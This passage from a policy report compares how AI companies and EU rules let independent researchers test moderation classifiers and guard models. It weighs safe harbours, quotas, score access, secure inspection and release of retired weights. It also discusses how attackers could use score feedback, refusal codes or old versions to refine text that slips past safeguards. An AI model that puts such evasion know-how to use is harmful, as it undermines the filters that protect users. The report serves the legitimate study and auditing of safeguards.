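| OpenAI | Widened its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper; had an appeals process | The 2026 consumer terms still ban bypassing safeguards and offer appeals; embedded assessors |
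| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security research only, with good faith at its own discretion; no appeals process | Bypassing guardrails requires prior authorisation; bounties on Fable 5; access for METR |
| Google | Bug bounty but no safe harbour | Possible scientific exceptions to its use policy; none stated in the ban in its API terms |
| Meta | Safe harbour for security research only, at its own discretion | Llama 4 policy bans circumventing safety measures, with no research exemption |

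Of the other three companies, Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers reported harmful output immediately, but Cohere made no explicit legal promise, according to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour but had appeals processes. The paper appeared in March 2024, and most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft later that month.

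More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have given selected evaluators much deeper access, but under their general terms, uninvited researchers are in much the same position as before.

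### Schemes for reporting flaws

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised, does not take legal action over it, grants limited exemptions from its terms and supports researchers if someone else sues them. The protection applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a small platform that uses OpenAI's moderation endpoint cannot authorise researchers to test that endpoint.

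HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but a customer has not necessarily adopted the safe harbour. There is also no independent arbiter for disputes over good faith. For its older scheme covering security research, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers companies and researchers who disagree to common best practice.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, was written for conventional security flaws and is poorly suited to classifier research. Researchers may take only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One example is enough to prove that a classifier can fail, but researchers may need thousands of examples to estimate how often it fails. The policy also asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

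Longpre and several co-authors followed up in 2025 by proposing standard AI flaw reports and a centre to pass them on to every affected company. This would be useful for guard models, since a flaw in one may also affect models trained from it and products that run it. A standard report on a classifier would need to give the version, threshold and date of each test, and the number of attempts and failures.

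### Access rights in Europe

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, so the company does not choose them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

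Whether the data-access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to a moderation tool depends on who runs it. A researcher could ask a very large social network for data on its own classifier, such as the scores and final decisions for a sample of posts. The network can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a service for developers, not a platform, so the rules don't apply to it directly. They would cover a chatbot's built-in classifier only if the European Commission designated the chatbot, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine.

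Even where the rules apply, Article 40 gives access to data, and it is unclear whether that includes running new texts through a classifier. Existing records could show how many posts the classifier flagged in each language, but they would contain few pairs of posts that differ by only one word, which an auditor needs to isolate that word's effect.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a right to test. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Signatories promise, with some exceptions, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with access to both that version and the safeguarded one could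 measure what the classifiers add, as Anthropic did by comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5.

The code also contains a safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow its rules. Signatories ordinarily may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. They still choose the evaluators, but must publish their selection criteria. The code covers a guard model or moderation endpoint that a company offers separately only if it is itself one of these advanced models.

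### Keeping old versions callable

A provider that replaces a classifier can keep the old version running under a fixed name. Any customer can then call that version, so no one has to decide which researchers get access. OpenAI does this with dated snapshots until it retires them. Many providers offer less. Only two of the five moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues compared had disclosed the date of the underlying model.

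Computing is the main cost of keeping an old classifier available to researchers, and it need not be high. If the classifier needs one graphics card rented at $2 an hour, running it all year would cost $17,520, but running it for one week every three months would cost $1,344. Researchers could save their queries for those weeks. Storage would cost very little, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision.

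An attacker could use the old version too and compare its answers with the new version's. But they would have to do so on a monitored service, and anything they found in the old version would still have to work on the new one.

### Quotas for research

A provider can also raise the rate limit for approved researchers and give them written permission to run adversarial tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 attempts. These take 60 days at OpenAI's free limit, but would take three days at 100,000 requests a day.

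Jigsaw gave Perspective's users larger quotas on request, and OpenAI has a researcher access programme with free credits. The provider pays for the computing and for staff to read applications. Longpre and colleagues found that the reading of applications often fails. Researchers without contacts at a company might get no reply, possibly because there were too few staff for the number of applications.

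"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests letting universities and non-profits, rather than AI companies, approve researchers. Each partner would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing and data with researchers, could help draw up the list of partners. Meta has used a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as intermediary for access to its social media data. The list of partners is the weak point, because a company could approve a few friendly institutions and exclude its critics.

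### Scores for researchers, verdicts for everyone else

A provider that shows the public only a verdict could give approved researchers the numeric score behind it. The classifier has usually calculated that score anyway, so sharing it would take little work beyond vetting the researchers. OpenAI already gives scores to approved users of its CSAM classifier.

For built-in classifiers, researchers also need to know which component acted. Longpre and colleagues note that testers often cannot tell whether a moderation endpoint caught a request, the model itself declined or the user interface cut off the answer. A short code attached to each refusal would identify the component. If everyone received the code, attackers could also use it to learn which safeguard to work on next, which is a reason to limit it to researchers.

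Someone could steal a researcher's password and use the classifier's scores to refine harmful text. A provider can reduce this risk by limiting the rate of requests and rounding the scores. Two decimal places are precise enough for most work on thresholds, but rounding would have hidden the scores that matched to eight decimal places and made Nogara and colleagues suspect a fault in Perspective's German model.

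### Inspection on the provider's premises or by remote connection

Statistical offices have long let approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms and take out only results that staff have checked. A provider could do the same with a classifier. A researcher would work on the provider's computers, in person or remotely, with access to weights, gradients and training records, and could take away error rates and explanations but not the model. The closest existing arrangements are those for OpenAI's embedded assessors and METR's staff at Anthropic, though neither company set them up specifically to study classifiers.

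Controlled access is the only one of these arrangements that would let outsiders look for the cause of an error in a classifier still in use. It is also the most expensive per researcher, because the provider has to screen people, supervise their work and check what they take out. Few researchers will get access, and at present the providers choose them. A second team can repeat the work only if the provider admits it too.

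A provider that hosts the inspection may see every test and prepare for the next one. The researcher can guard against this by holding back some test texts and sending them later through an ordinary account, if the terms allow it. The Digital Services Act offers a model for choosing researchers more independently, since a regulator approves them and the company can only raise objections.

### Releasing a classifier after retirement

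A provider could publish a classifier's weights some time after replacing it. Researchers could then repeat earlier studies at any later date and trace old errors to their causes. Hartmann and colleagues want something similar from Jigsaw. Meta's older Llama Guard models show the value of keeping past versions available, but Meta released them while they were current, so they do not show how a delayed release would work.

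The risk of giving outsiders access to an old classifier depends on how many mistakes it shares with the new one, and the provider can measure this before deciding whether to grant access. Suppose the new classifier misses 1% of harmful texts. If it also misses 2% of the harmful texts that got past the old one, practising on the old version only doubles an attacker's chance per attempt. If it misses 40% of them, the provider should wait. The provider would have to repeat the check with texts written to defeat the old classifier, because attackers would write them.

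Hosting an old classifier's files is inexpensive, but checking them for private or licensed data may not be, and the provider cannot take them back after release. A CSAM classifier is a poor candidate because its weights might reveal something about the images used to train it. Public release offers the most independence because nobody selects the researchers, but their findings come too late to protect the old classifier's users.

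The table compares the five arrangements. It leaves out the risk that attackers will practise on another developer's open classifier, because no single provider can prevent that.

| Arrangement | Replication | Adversarial testing | Academic evaluation | Misuse routes that stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions kept callable | Yes, while the version stays online | Within the usual rate limits and terms | Comparisons over time; no extra detail | Gradients; unobserved rehearsal |
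| Research quotas | Only with a fixed version | Yes, with enough attempts and written permission | Larger samples and more groups | Gradients; unobserved rehearsal, if the provider monitors use |
| Raw scores for approved researchers | Only with a fixed version | Shows near misses; attempts still limited | Thresholds and calibration | Gradients; unobserved rehearsal; public use of the score as a target |
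| Secure inspection | Only for teams the provider admits | Efficient searches using gradients | Causes of errors; publication depends on the terms | All four, unless an insider leaks material |
| Delayed release of retired classifiers | Yes, permanently | No cap on attempts, but only on the old version | Full access to the old version's weights | Gradients of the current classifier and direct rehearsal on it; practice on its predecessor becomes possible |
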